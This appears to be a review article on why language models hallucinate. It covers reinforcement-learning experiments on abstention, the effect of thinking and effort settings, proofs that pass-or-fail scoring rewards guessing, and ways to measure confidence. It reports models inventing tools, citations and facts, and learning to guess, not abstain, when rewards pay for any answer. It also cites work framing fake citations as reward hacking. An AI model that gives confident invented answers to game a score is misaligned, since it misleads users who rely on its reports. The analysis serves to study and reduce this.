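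The team then repeated the training but replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions on which only "I don't know" earned the point. Afterward, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems. It also refused 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens live, although this training had included only mathematics. The model still wrote out its thinking before answering, so thinking doesn't by itself prevent a model from abstaining.

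This is the best evidence that the reward matters, because the team changed only which replies earned the reward and the training problems needed to make that change. The effect varied by model. The smallest, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, still refused only 4% of the word problems after the change. It learned to abstain only when unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training data. The extra refusals also reduced accuracy somewhat on ordinary problems.

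### What the thinking adds

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning makes models invent tools, which are outside programs that a model can use by writing the program's name and inputs. They wrote requests that each required one of 296 tools, then withheld that tool. In one test the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The model should have replied that it couldn't do the task, but a model that hallucinated might make up a function for telling the time, along with the time it returned.

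The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct twice by reinforcement learning, using the same reward and the same tasks, which required tools. Only one of the two models had to write out its thinking before using a tool.

| Model | Hallucinated with no tools | Hallucinated with an irrelevant tool | Score on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without thinking | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
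| Trained with thinking | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the thinking is more closely tied to the rise than reinforcement learning in general. The table partly supports this, but the model that thought also learned the task far better. Its score rose by 0.23, compared with 0.06 for the other model. It had therefore developed a much stronger habit of using tools, and this alone might explain part of the difference. A fairer comparison would use versions of the two models that had reached the same score.

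Another complication with the no-tools test is that its requests name the tool the user wants, for instance by asking the model to look up an address with a restaurant-address tool. A model that has learned to do as users ask might pretend to use the tool to comply.

When the team trained the model only on school mathematics, without tools, its tool hallucinations still rose as its mathematics improved, so the habit of using tools can't be the whole explanation. The tool-trained model's scores on two tests of following instructions fell by less than three points, so it hadn't simply become bad at that either.

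Yin and colleagues also compared the internal activity of the model they had trained on mathematics with that of the original model. The two were similar on mathematics problems but differed much more on tool requests. This fits the idea that training in one subject can have side effects in another, but it doesn't show that the changes in activity caused the hallucinations.

Some models let users switch thinking on or off without retraining. Switching it on raised the hallucination rate of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B from 4.1% to 5.4% on requests with no tools, a difference of about four requests out of 296, and from 36.2% to 56.8% on requests with an irrelevant tool. For the larger Qwen3-32B, the rate rose from 5.1% to 8.8% with no tools and from 46.6% to 50.7% with an irrelevant tool. Three of these four increases are under five points, while training with thinking raised the rates by 45 and 55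 points. The two sets of figures come from different models, but they suggest that most of the increase comes from training.

Kirichenko and colleagues instead varied how long a model could think. They cut off s1.1's thinking at limits ranging from 512 to 4,096 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) and made it answer. With more thinking, the model became more accurate on answerable mathematics problems, but it abstained no more often on unanswerable ones in one dataset and less often in another. DeepSeek's reasoning model followed the same trend, while OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

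Thinking sometimes reduces hallucination slightly. The *HalluWorld* benchmark (2026) checks models' claims against a reference model of a world. On its hardest settings, Claude Opus 4.6 hallucinated 19.5% of the time without thinking and 17.8% in what appears to be its thinking mode, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell from 20.0% to 17.9%. o3, whose PersonQA result had caused the concern, had the lowest average on these settings, at 15.5%.

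### The same model at two effort settings

Companies now often let users choose how much effort a model puts into thinking. Comparing two settings of one model on AA-Omniscience comes close to isolating the effect of thinking, because the model's training and stored knowledge are the same at both settings. The number of claims also hardly varies, since each question calls for one short answer.

| Model and setting | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate | Net score |
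|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 48.9% | 2.1% | 49.0% | 4.2% | 46.8 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58.3% | 4.8% | 36.9% | 11.4% | 53.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 61.1% | 16.5% | 22.4% | 42.5% | 44.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | 61.6% | 19.1% | 19.3% | 49.8% | 42.5 |

The accuracy figures and hallucination rates come from Suprmind's compilation, and the other columns are calculated from them. Jackson and colleagues' live results confirm only Carbon's net score at the high setting.

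In both models, more effort added 2.6 wrong answers per hundred questions. Carbon also gained 9.4 correct answers per hundred, while Astra gained only 0.5. The test had 3,000 questions, so the extra wrong answers are unlikely to be due to chance, but Astra's gain in accuracy could easily be noise.

About 78% of the additional answers Carbon gave with the extra effort were right, compared with only about 16% of Astra's. Carbon therefore seems to have recalled or worked out facts that it had missed at medium effort, though it may also have become more willing to give answers it already suspected. Astra's additional answers look much more like guesses. When an instruction pushed GPT-5-mini to guess on SimpleQA, only about one in ten of its extra answers was right. The hallucination rate alone would suggest that the extra effort did more harm to Carbon, because Carbon's rate nearly tripled.

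For Carbon, the high setting is better unless a wrong answer does more than about 3.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good. For Astra, the max setting is better only if a wrong answer does less than about a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good. Jackson and colleagues found a similar pattern for Astra on the first version of the test, where its net score was 44 at high effort and 43 at extra-high. Claude Fable 5.1 also gains little from the max setting, with 67% accuracy at extra-high effort and 68% at max.

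An effort setting may change more than how long a model thinks. A company can train a model to behave differently at each setting, for example by rewarding short thinking at medium effort, and outsiders can't check whether it has. Even so, these pairs show that the effect of additional thinking on hallucination depends on whether the model can find the answer by thinking longer.

### Longer replies and more claims

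In ordinary use, a model can go wrong by writing too much, which can't happen on a test with one short answer per question. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) studied longer replies, using 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model played the user and asked two follow-up questions, so each conversation had three turns. The tested model was told to cite sources for its factual claims.

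For the three subjects other than programming, the team took up to five claims from each reply and looked up their sources. A claim counted as a hallucination if its source was wrong, didn't exist or didn't support the claim. This includes true statements with bad citations, so these rates are higher than the share of false statements. The automatic judge agreed with human annotators on 97% of decisions about whether a source was right and 88% of those about whether it supported the claim.

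The law figures are the percentage of claims that were hallucinations, and the coding figures are the percentage of replies with at least one hallucination. The average covers all four subjects.

| Model | Law | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.8% | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5, thinking | 46.9% | 41.2% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.4% | 36.8% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 33.5% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
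| GPT-5.2, thinking, with web search | 35.6% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with web search | 33.0% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 56.4% | 67.8% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, thinking | 55.7% | 74.6% | 76.8% |

Thinking lowered the average hallucination rate by seven points for GPT-5 and five for GPT-5.2. It didn't change the average for DeepSeek's model, whose coding results got worse. About 30% of what the best system, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, produced still failed the check. These results are from February 2026, and newer models have since replaced all of these.

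When Fan and colleagues varied the effort setting on the legal questions, the longer replies contained more errors in total, although each claim was about as reliable. At high effort, Opus 4.5 cited 1,073 different sources, against 734 at low effort, while its hallucination rate barely changed, from 46.2% to 44.8%. Because the high-effort replies contained more claims, the sample included about 650 unsupported claims at high effort and about 550 at low effort. The real increase is probably larger, since the team sampled at most five claims from each reply.

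GPT-5.2 also cited more sources when it thought harder, but it made fewer unsupported claims, with about 380 in the sample at high effort compared with about 590 without thinking. Its hallucination rate was 46.4% without thinking, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high, so most of the improvement came from turning thinking on. A model can make more claims without making more false ones, so OpenAI's explanation of the o3 result can't be a general rule about reasoning models.

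Thinking also affected the two models differently in a separate test of short questions about obscure or made-up things. With thinking on, GPT-5.2 abstained much more often, especially on the obscure ones, while DeepSeek's model abstained less often. Both were more likely to abstain when asked about a painting or research paper that didn't exist than about a real one that few people had written about. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because a model has learned a little about an obscure item, enough to make a guess worthwhile, but nothing about an invented one.

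Models abstained far less in long replies than on these short questions, so a model that readily declines a short question may still make up details in a long reply. This may be why Claude Haiku 4.5, which seldom made up answers on AA-Omniscience, had an average hallucination rate of 79.5% on HalluHard, much higher than the larger Opus 4.5's.

Web search reduced the problem but didn't remove it. On questions about research papers, search cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a wrong or invented source from 28.1% to 6.4%. Even with search, 51.6% of the model's claims weren't supported by the source, down from 73.8% without it. One likely reason is that many papers are PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the search results.

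For programming, the team checked whole replies for three kinds of invention: packages that don't exist, imports of things a package doesn't contain, and calls to functions or options that don't exist. For example, a call to `pandas.read_jsonl` would count, because the pandas library has no such function, though the name looks right to many programmers. Invented function calls were the most common kind. A single invention made the whole reply a failure, so longer code had more chances to fail. Thinking still lowered GPT-5's failure rate in Scala, R and Elixir, but not in Python.

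In the subjects that required citations, hallucinations became more common in later turns of a conversation, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply appeared again later. In coding, hallucinations became less common, apparently because the user's requests narrowed from building a program to fixing one function. The follow-up questions never depended on running the code, so later replies could succeed even if the first one had invented a function.

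## Why does training push models to guess?

Pretraining teaches a model to write text that resembles its training text, and a made-up birthday resembles that text as closely as a real one. Most tests of finished models then score both a wrong answer and "I don't know" as zero, so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues published this argument in *Nature* in April 2026, after OpenAI released a first version in September 2025. Their proofs hold under their stated assumptions. They also claim that public tests lead developers to build models that guess, which is plausible, but they offer little direct evidence for it.

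### Judging statements and producing them

Kalai and colleagues start with the task of judging whether a given statement is valid, which looks easier than writing a valid one. They prove that a pretrained model that often fails at this task must also produce many false statements.

They consider a set of plausible statements, each of which is either valid or an error. "I don't know" counts as valid. They assume that the training text contains no errors, which rules out bad data as the cause, and they expect real training text to lead to more errors. They then imagine a quiz in which half the items are valid statements, which appear as often as they do in the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can be used to classify the items, because it assigns a probability to every statement. An item is classified as valid if its probability is higher than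 one divided by the number of possible errors, and as an error otherwise.

The theorem connects the quiz to the text the model writes:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the quiz − (number of valid statements ÷ number of errors) − δ

The last two terms are usually small because there are many more wrong birthdays than right ones, and because δ, a measure of miscalibration, should be close to zero after pretraining.

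The factor of two comes from comparing how often errors appear in the model's writing and in the quiz. A model can fail the quiz by accepting an error or by rejecting a valid statement. It accepts an error only if its probability of writing that error is above one divided by the number of errors. The quiz presents each error with half that threshold probability, so accepted errors are at least twice as common in the model's writing as in the quiz. The model rejects a valid statement when it gives that statement too little probability. If the model is calibrated, the missing probability must go to other low-probability statements, nearly all of which are errors.

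If a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, the model can do no better than give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the quiz threshold of 1/364, which is set by the 364 wrong dates. The model therefore labels every date an error, which is right for the false half of the quiz and wrong for the true half. Its minimum error rate when it names a date is twice its 50% quiz error rate, minus 1/364, or 99.7%. Its actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

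### Why pretraining produces calibrated models

Calibration usually means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The theorem requires only a weaker condition, which is that statements the model gives a probability above the quiz threshold make up the same share of its output as of the training text. The difference between the two shares is δ.

Pretraining tends to remove this difference. If a model gave its favoured statements too much probability overall, lowering those probabilities slightly by the same factor would improve its predictions of the training text. Training searches for improvements like this, so a large δ would mean that it had missed an easy one. The preprint from OpenAI reproduces a plot that gives some evidence that real models behave this way. When GPT-4 answered multiple-choice questions, its probabilities closely matched its success rate after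 pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning.

### Facts that appear only once

For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum hallucination rate for a pretrained model, which should be about equal to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should make up at least about 20% of birthdays. This rate is the wrong-answer share, or wrong answers divided by all responses.

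The proof uses the facts seen only once to estimate how many facts the model never saw, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the butterflies in a collection belong to species caught only once, there is about a one-in-five chance that the next butterfly will belong to a new species. In the same way, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, about a fifth of birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. The proof holds even if the model remembers every fact in its training text.

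The model has no information about those birthdays. In Kalai and colleagues' proof, someone could pick the true dates at random after training, and the model would behave exactly the same. Yet a calibrated model names a date for these people, because it imitates how often its training text gives a birthday. Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text would make it abstain more often in general, but wouldn't teach it to abstain specifically on the facts it lacks.

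The exact lower bound on the error rate is the once-seen share minus three corrections. The first is two divided by the number of wrong answers per question, which is about half a percentage point for birthdays. The second is (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples, and the third is δ. If the once-seen share is 20% and calibration is perfect, the bound is about 19% with a billion training examples and below 8% with a million. The bound holds with a probability of at least 99%.

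Under the same assumptions, the error rate need not be much higher than this. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated learner that memorises every answer it has seen and guesses at random for the rest. Its error rate is close to the once-seen share. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of the result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), but it did not include questions or abstentions. Kalai and colleagues add both, and report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the link between once-seen facts, calibration and hallucination.

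Besides calibration and error-free text, the result assumes that each fact can be written in only one way, that knowing one answer doesn't help predict another, and that users ask about each fact in proportion to how often it appears in the training text. The article acknowledges that the last assumption is unrealistic and suggests that real error rates would be higher, which seems right for users who ask about more obscure things than people usually write about.

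The bound also doesn't account for some well-known hallucinations. Researchers list their papers on web pages, in CVs and in later articles, so few references should appear only once in the training text, yet models often invent references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is a poor fit between the model and the task, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. Counting letters is a clearer case of poor fit. In ten trials run for the OpenAI preprint, the non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". Models process text in chunks such as "EEP" rather than single letters, which makes the letters hard to count. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one D. Better reasoning can fix this kind of error, but it can't supply facts that were missing from the training text, such as a person's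 birthday.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to remove such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist through this stage because most tests reward guessing. If a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention, a model whose best answer has a probability *q* of being right earns *q* points on average by answering and 0 by abstaining. Answering is therefore better whenever *q* is above zero.

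A randomly guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over thousands of such questions, a model that guesses will get more answers right than an equally knowledgeable one that abstains.

Penalizing errors discourages guessing when confidence is low. If a wrong answer loses *L* points, answering earns *q* − (1 − *q*)*L* points on average. This is above zero only when *q* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*), the confidence threshold *t*. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 3 gives 0.75, and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. (The preprint mistakenly lists a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 threshold.) A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving *t* points for an abstention and 0 for an error. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit, answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be right.

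Neither idea is new. The engineer C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970, and exam boards have long deducted marks for wrong answers. India's engineering entrance exam does this, and the American SAT once did.

### How popular tests treat abstention

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The nine included GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which use multiple-choice questions; SWE-bench, which runs a model's software fixes against tests; and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

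The exception was WildBench, in which a second model rates replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a fair reply that may contain hallucinations gets 5 or 6, and one that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4. A reply of "I don't know" might therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

The survey covers a small number of tests, which the team chose for their influence. One of its leaderboards, the Open LLM Leaderboard, stopped updating in 2025. Some established tests also reward abstention. For example, a question in the Bias Benchmark for QA describes a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and asks who planted the bomb. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same criticism of pass-or-fail scoring, but it adds little independent evidence because its eight examples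 are all in Kalai and colleagues' survey.

The way people report a test's results can also remove its protection against guessing. Wei and colleagues designed SimpleQA so that an ideal model would skip questions when it wasn't confident, but people often report accuracy as the main result.

### Stating the penalty in the question

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, which include the scoring rules in the question. For instance, a question might state that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses 3. Usually the rubric is closed, meaning the model gets the question without the scoring rules.

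The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the situation. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than overstating how much weight an elevator can carry. If a test doesn't state its penalty, a model may do badly only because its developer had a different penalty in mind. If the test does state it, one model can be the best at every penalty by adjusting how often it abstains. The OpenAI preprint calls this adjustment behavioural calibration, and a tester can check it by comparing correct and wrong answers across thresholds.

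Kalai and colleagues want existing tests such as SWE-bench to adopt open rubrics, because they doubt that more specialised hallucination tests would help. They acknowledge that closed rubrics better reflect ordinary use, since few people tell a chatbot how confident it should be before answering. A model could learn to follow stated penalties perfectly and still misjudge the stakes when a user doesn't mention them.

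### The two-answer experiment

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether accuracy scores would discourage a developer from adopting a simple safeguard. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all since replaced by newer models, on SimpleQA. With the safeguard, a model answered each question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. The system gave the first answer if they agreed and replied "I don't know" if they didn't.

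The table shows the results without a stated penalty. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the accuracy and net scores that Kalai and colleagues report, so rounding could shift them by about a point.

| Model | Correct, no check | Wrong, no check | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
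| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed two to four wrong answers for every correct one. That is a good trade for most uses, but the check lowered every model's accuracy by 3 to 13 points, so a company that cared only about accuracy would reject it. It also left many errors in place, including about two-thirds of Opus 4.5's wrong answers, presumably in most cases because the model made the same mistake twice.

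The article's row for GPT-5 may describe a different model. *Reproducing the experiments*, the instructions for rerunning the code, lists GPT-5.2 with a total cost of $2,778.56, the same total the article gives for GPT-5.

The team next added the scoring rules to each question. The table below gives the net scores.

| Model | Rules hidden, no check | Rules hidden, with check | Rules stated, no check | Rules stated, with check |
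|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 52 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 28 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 21 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 | 14 | 17 |

Once a wrong answer loses a point, the check helps every model, whether or not the prompt states the scoring rules. Stating the rules also raised Grok 4's score by 20 points and GPT-5's by 13 before any check, because the models abstained more when told about the penalty.

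Kalai and colleagues also report that a different safeguard raised scores by one or two points when the rules stated that there was no penalty. When the model's two answers disagreed, it picked the better one instead of abstaining. This result is weaker support for their case, because having two attempts would probably help on any test.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the questions stated the rules. A system that always replied "I don't know" would have beaten them by scoring zero. These negative scores mean that each model got fewer than 75% of its answers right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. With one exception across all the settings, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. They may have overestimated their chances of being right or given too little weight to the rules, but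 we can't tell which from the scores alone.

### Do leaderboards steer training?

The two-line proof shows how to get the best score on a test. It doesn't show that models learn to do this, because a model under a closed rubric never sees the scoring. Leaderboards can cause hallucinations only if developers train models to raise these scores or keep the versions that score best. Kalai and colleagues state that developers do use scores to choose data, designs and training methods. This is plausible because companies advertise the results, but the article doesn't measure how much this practice affects abstention. In its note on the preprint, OpenAI also accepts that tests don't directly cause hallucinations.

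The evidence is better for the rewards used in training. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, models nearly stopped refusing unanswerable questions after training with a pass-or-fail reward. Most of them refused far more often when about 10% of the training problems were unanswerable and only "I don't know" was rewarded on those. But companies also use pass-or-fail rewards because automatic checks are cheap, so the rewards could stay the same even if every leaderboard introduced penalties. A company can also change its rewards without waiting for the leaderboards. That includes OpenAI, where three of the article's four authors work or have worked.

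A model may invent an answer because it can't retrieve the fact or because its training rewarded answering. Kalai and colleagues name both causes but don't separate them in an experiment. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out this gap and tries to fill it by comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model knows roughly as little in both cases, but an honest reply would be different. The paper presents this as an addition to Kalai and colleagues' argument, not as a correction.

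Test designers can also weaken the incentive to train models to guess without penalising errors, by telling models that wrong answers carry no penalty, as Epoch AI does. This is an open rubric with a penalty of zero, and a model that is cautious elsewhere loses little on the test if it follows the instruction. With a similar instruction, GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini on accuracy. If most tests included one, companies could train models to abstain in ordinary use and still compete on accuracy.

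OpenAI argues that one good hallucination test, a commonly suggested fix, would have little effect against hundreds that reward guessing. The preprint contrasts this with the habit some chatbots had of opening replies with "Certainly". One test could help a developer remove that habit, because dropping the word doesn't lower the model's scores on other tests, whereas abstaining does. OpenAI also argues that improving accuracy won't eliminate hallucinations, because accuracy can't reach 100% on real questions, some of which have no answer that anyone could find.

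### What the bound implies for finished models

The bound on once-seen facts applies to pretrained models and does not set a minimum error rate for the assistants people use. A model that has memorized every birthday in its training text and replies "I don't know" about everyone else never hallucinates. In the 20% example, it abstains on a fifth of the questions where its training text would have given a date, so its δ is about 20% and the bound drops to zero. Kalai and colleagues accept this and write that a well-aligned model should be poorly calibrated in their sense, meaning that it should abstain more often than its training text does. Such a model can still be well calibrated in the usual sense, with stated confidence that matches its success rate.

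Papers disagree about whether hallucination is unavoidable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that basic limits and imperfect data guarantee some hallucination, and that badly designed tests add more. OpenAI's preprint argues that hallucination is unavoidable only in base models, which have had only pretraining. Its counterexample is a question-answering database with a calculator, which could answer a fixed list of questions and decline the rest without inventing anything.

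The reply is correct, but such a system would not be very useful. Much of the disagreement is about whether a model has to be useful on a wide range of questions. The preprint cites Kalavasis and colleagues and Kleinberg and Mullainathan, who found that models that generalise beyond their training text must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. A model can always avoid a false statement by declining to answer, but to do so without giving up many correct answers, it has to recognise which facts it lacks. The theorem doesn't show how well a model can do that.

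### Do the low rates of late 2026 fit the explanation?

On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had hallucination rates of 4% and 11%. This supports the claim that hallucination is not inevitable after pretraining, because both models must have gaps in their knowledge, and they usually decline to answer when they don't know.

The results are less clear about incentives. Google and DeepSeek, whose V4 Pro had a rate of 94%, both face pressure from accuracy leaderboards, so that pressure can't explain the difference between them. The leaderboards might still push every company to build models that guess, with some companies resisting more than others.

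Leaderboards have also changed since the survey. Artificial Analysis now counts both accuracy and the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience towards its overall index. Under its weights, a model with Argon's results would gain from an extra guess only if it had more than a 50% chance of being right. For a model with Fable 5.1's results, even replacing an abstention with a correct answer would slightly lower its score, because the hallucination rate's denominator would shrink, raising the rate. On this test, at least, a company that wants a high ranking has good reason to train its models to abstain.

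Google's low rates could therefore be a response to better incentives, as Kalai and colleagues would predict. They could also come from customer complaints about invented answers, or from better training methods that would have appeared anyway. A direct test would be to train several versions of one model, then release the most accurate version in one case and the version with the highest net score in the other. If the incentive explanation is right, the version chosen for accuracy should guess more than the version chosen for net score, and the gap should widen with each round of selection.

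## How can we tell whether a model knows what it does not know?

A model's confidence usually helps predict whether its answer is right, but it is rarely reliable enough for the model to decline its wrong answers without also withholding many correct ones. Researchers test this by giving each answer a confidence score and comparing the scores with whether the answers were right. They look for calibration, meaning that answers given 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time, and for discrimination, meaning that right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. A model can be well calibrated and still discriminate poorly, or the reverse.

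### Where a confidence score comes from

The confidence score that takes the least computation uses the probabilities that a model assigns to tokens as it writes. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, take the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens in an answer. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the score is the cube root of 0.36, or about 0.71. Another method shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is true. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, subtract the model's raw score for "False" as the next word from its raw score for "True", then convert the difference *z* into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−*z*). A difference of 2 gives a probability of 88%.

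These methods add little or no computation, but companies often don't give users access to the probabilities. Token probabilities also depend on wording, so a model that might write either "NYC" or "New York" can look unsure about a city it knows well. In a reasoning model, the final answer often repeats the conclusion of the thinking, so its probability may be close to 1 even if the thinking was wrong.

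A second source is agreement among repeated answers. The tester asks the same question several times and counts how many replies match, or groups them by meaning so that "NYC" and "New York" count as one answer. This works with any model, but ten samples take about ten times as much computation as one. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that the score is also coarse, since five samples can only give steps of 20 percentage points. The most serious weakness is that a model can make the same mistake every time. Claude Opus 4.5 often seems to have done this in Kalai and colleagues' two-answer experiment, a minimal version of this method.

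The third source is the model's own stated confidence, such as "90% sure". This takes only a few extra tokens and works with any model. But the number is itself generated text, and ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) caution in *ConfidenceBench* that it may partly reflect the wording of the prompt. Most models also overstate their confidence.

The meaning of a reasoning model's stated confidence depends on when the tester asks for it. According to *CALIBER* (2026), confidence before thinking is about whether the model can solve the question, while confidence afterwards is about whether this particular answer is right. If a model solves a problem in half its attempts, its confidence should be 50% beforehand, but afterwards it could reasonably be 95% for one attempt and 10% for another.

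### Ten answers and four measures

Suppose a model answers ten questions, gets six right, and states one of three confidence levels each time.

| Stated confidence | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 1 |
| 70% | 2 | 1 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence is from the success rate. The tester sorts the answers into bands of similar confidence and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

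ECE = Σ (answers in band ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

At 90% confidence, three of the four answers are right, so confidence exceeds accuracy by 15 points. The gaps at 70% and 50% are about 3 and 17 points. The average gap, weighted by the share of answers at each confidence level, is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.033 + 0.3 × 0.167 = 0.12. The result can change if the tester draws the confidence bands differently.

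The Brier score avoids bands by averaging the squared error of each confidence score:

Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*p* − *y*)²

Here *p* is the stated confidence, and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a right answer adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81. The sum for the ten answers is 2.26, and dividing by ten gives a score of 0.226. Lower scores are better, and a model gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it actually assigns to being right.

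The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, measures discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 13 pairs and ties in seven, so the AUROC is (13 + 3.5)/24, or about 0.69.

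A risk-coverage curve shows how coverage and risk change when the model answers only if its confidence is above a cut-off. Coverage is the share of questions answered, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. In the example, answering everything gives 100% coverage and 40% risk. A cut-off of 70% gives 70% coverage and 29% risk. Raising the cut-off to 90% reduces risk only to 25%, while coverage falls to 40% and the model withholds half of its right answers.

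The next table keeps the same ten answers but changes the stated confidence.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 70% or 50%, as above | 0.12 | 0.226 | 0.69 |
| 60% every time | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 99% when right, 95% when wrong | 0.37 | 0.361 | 1.00 |

A model that gets six of ten answers right and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no help in deciding when to abstain, because any cut-off keeps all ten answers or drops all ten. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) use this example in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. A model that states 99% for its right answers and 95% for its wrong ones is badly overconfident, yet a cut-off of 97% would remove every error and keep every right answer.

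Poor calibration is therefore often easier to fix than poor discrimination. A tester can use questions with known answers to measure how often a model is right when it states 95% confidence, and then adjust its stated confidence to match, but no adjustment can separate right answers from wrong ones if they all have the same score. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, and here the only model that could abstain perfectly has the worst Brier score.

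### Scoring the decision to abstain

Every model should abstain from a question that has no answer, such as a dosage problem that leaves out the patient's weight. A question about an obscure person's birthday does have an answer, so only the models that don't know it should abstain.

When a question is unanswerable, the tester knows in advance that the model should abstain. The tester can then measure abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions the model declines, as AbstentionBench does. But a model that refuses everything has perfect recall, so the tester also needs to know how many answerable questions the model attempts. A model that declines 80 of 100 unanswerable questions and 30 of 100 answerable ones has a recall of 80% and attempts 70% of the questions it should.

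To judge abstention on answerable questions, the tester must find out what the model would have said. Zong and colleagues first let the model answer or abstain, then make it guess wherever it abstained. They calculate the share of wrong answers that the model avoided by abstaining and the share of correct answers that it still gave. Adding the shares and subtracting 1 gives a score of 0 for random abstention and 1 for perfect abstention.

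PopQA is a set of questions that includes many obscure facts. When GPT-5 mini was told to reply "I don't know" if uncertain on these questions, it withheld 88% of its wrong answers but kept only 47% of its correct ones, for a score of 0.35. Withholding the answers with the lowest stated confidence worked better, removing 66% of the wrong answers and keeping 82% of the correct ones, for a score of 0.48. GPT-5 mini's stated confidence therefore contained information that the model didn't use well when deciding for itself whether to answer. A small Llama model told to reply "I don't know" if uncertain answered only 0.2% of the questions.

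The same calculation gives a score of about 0.54 for the two-answer check by Kalai and colleagues, though it was tested on different questions. The check caught about 68% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors and kept 86% of its correct answers.

Forced guesses are an imperfect measure of what a model knows. Some are correct by luck, and a model that has just abstained may guess less accurately than it could, which would make its abstentions look better targeted than they were.

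### How well recent models state their confidence

ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models to state their confidence on 200 private multiple-choice questions. A quarter of the questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Someone who guessed at random among four options and stated 25% confidence would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five models did worse than that, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite last at 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question and scored 0.105.

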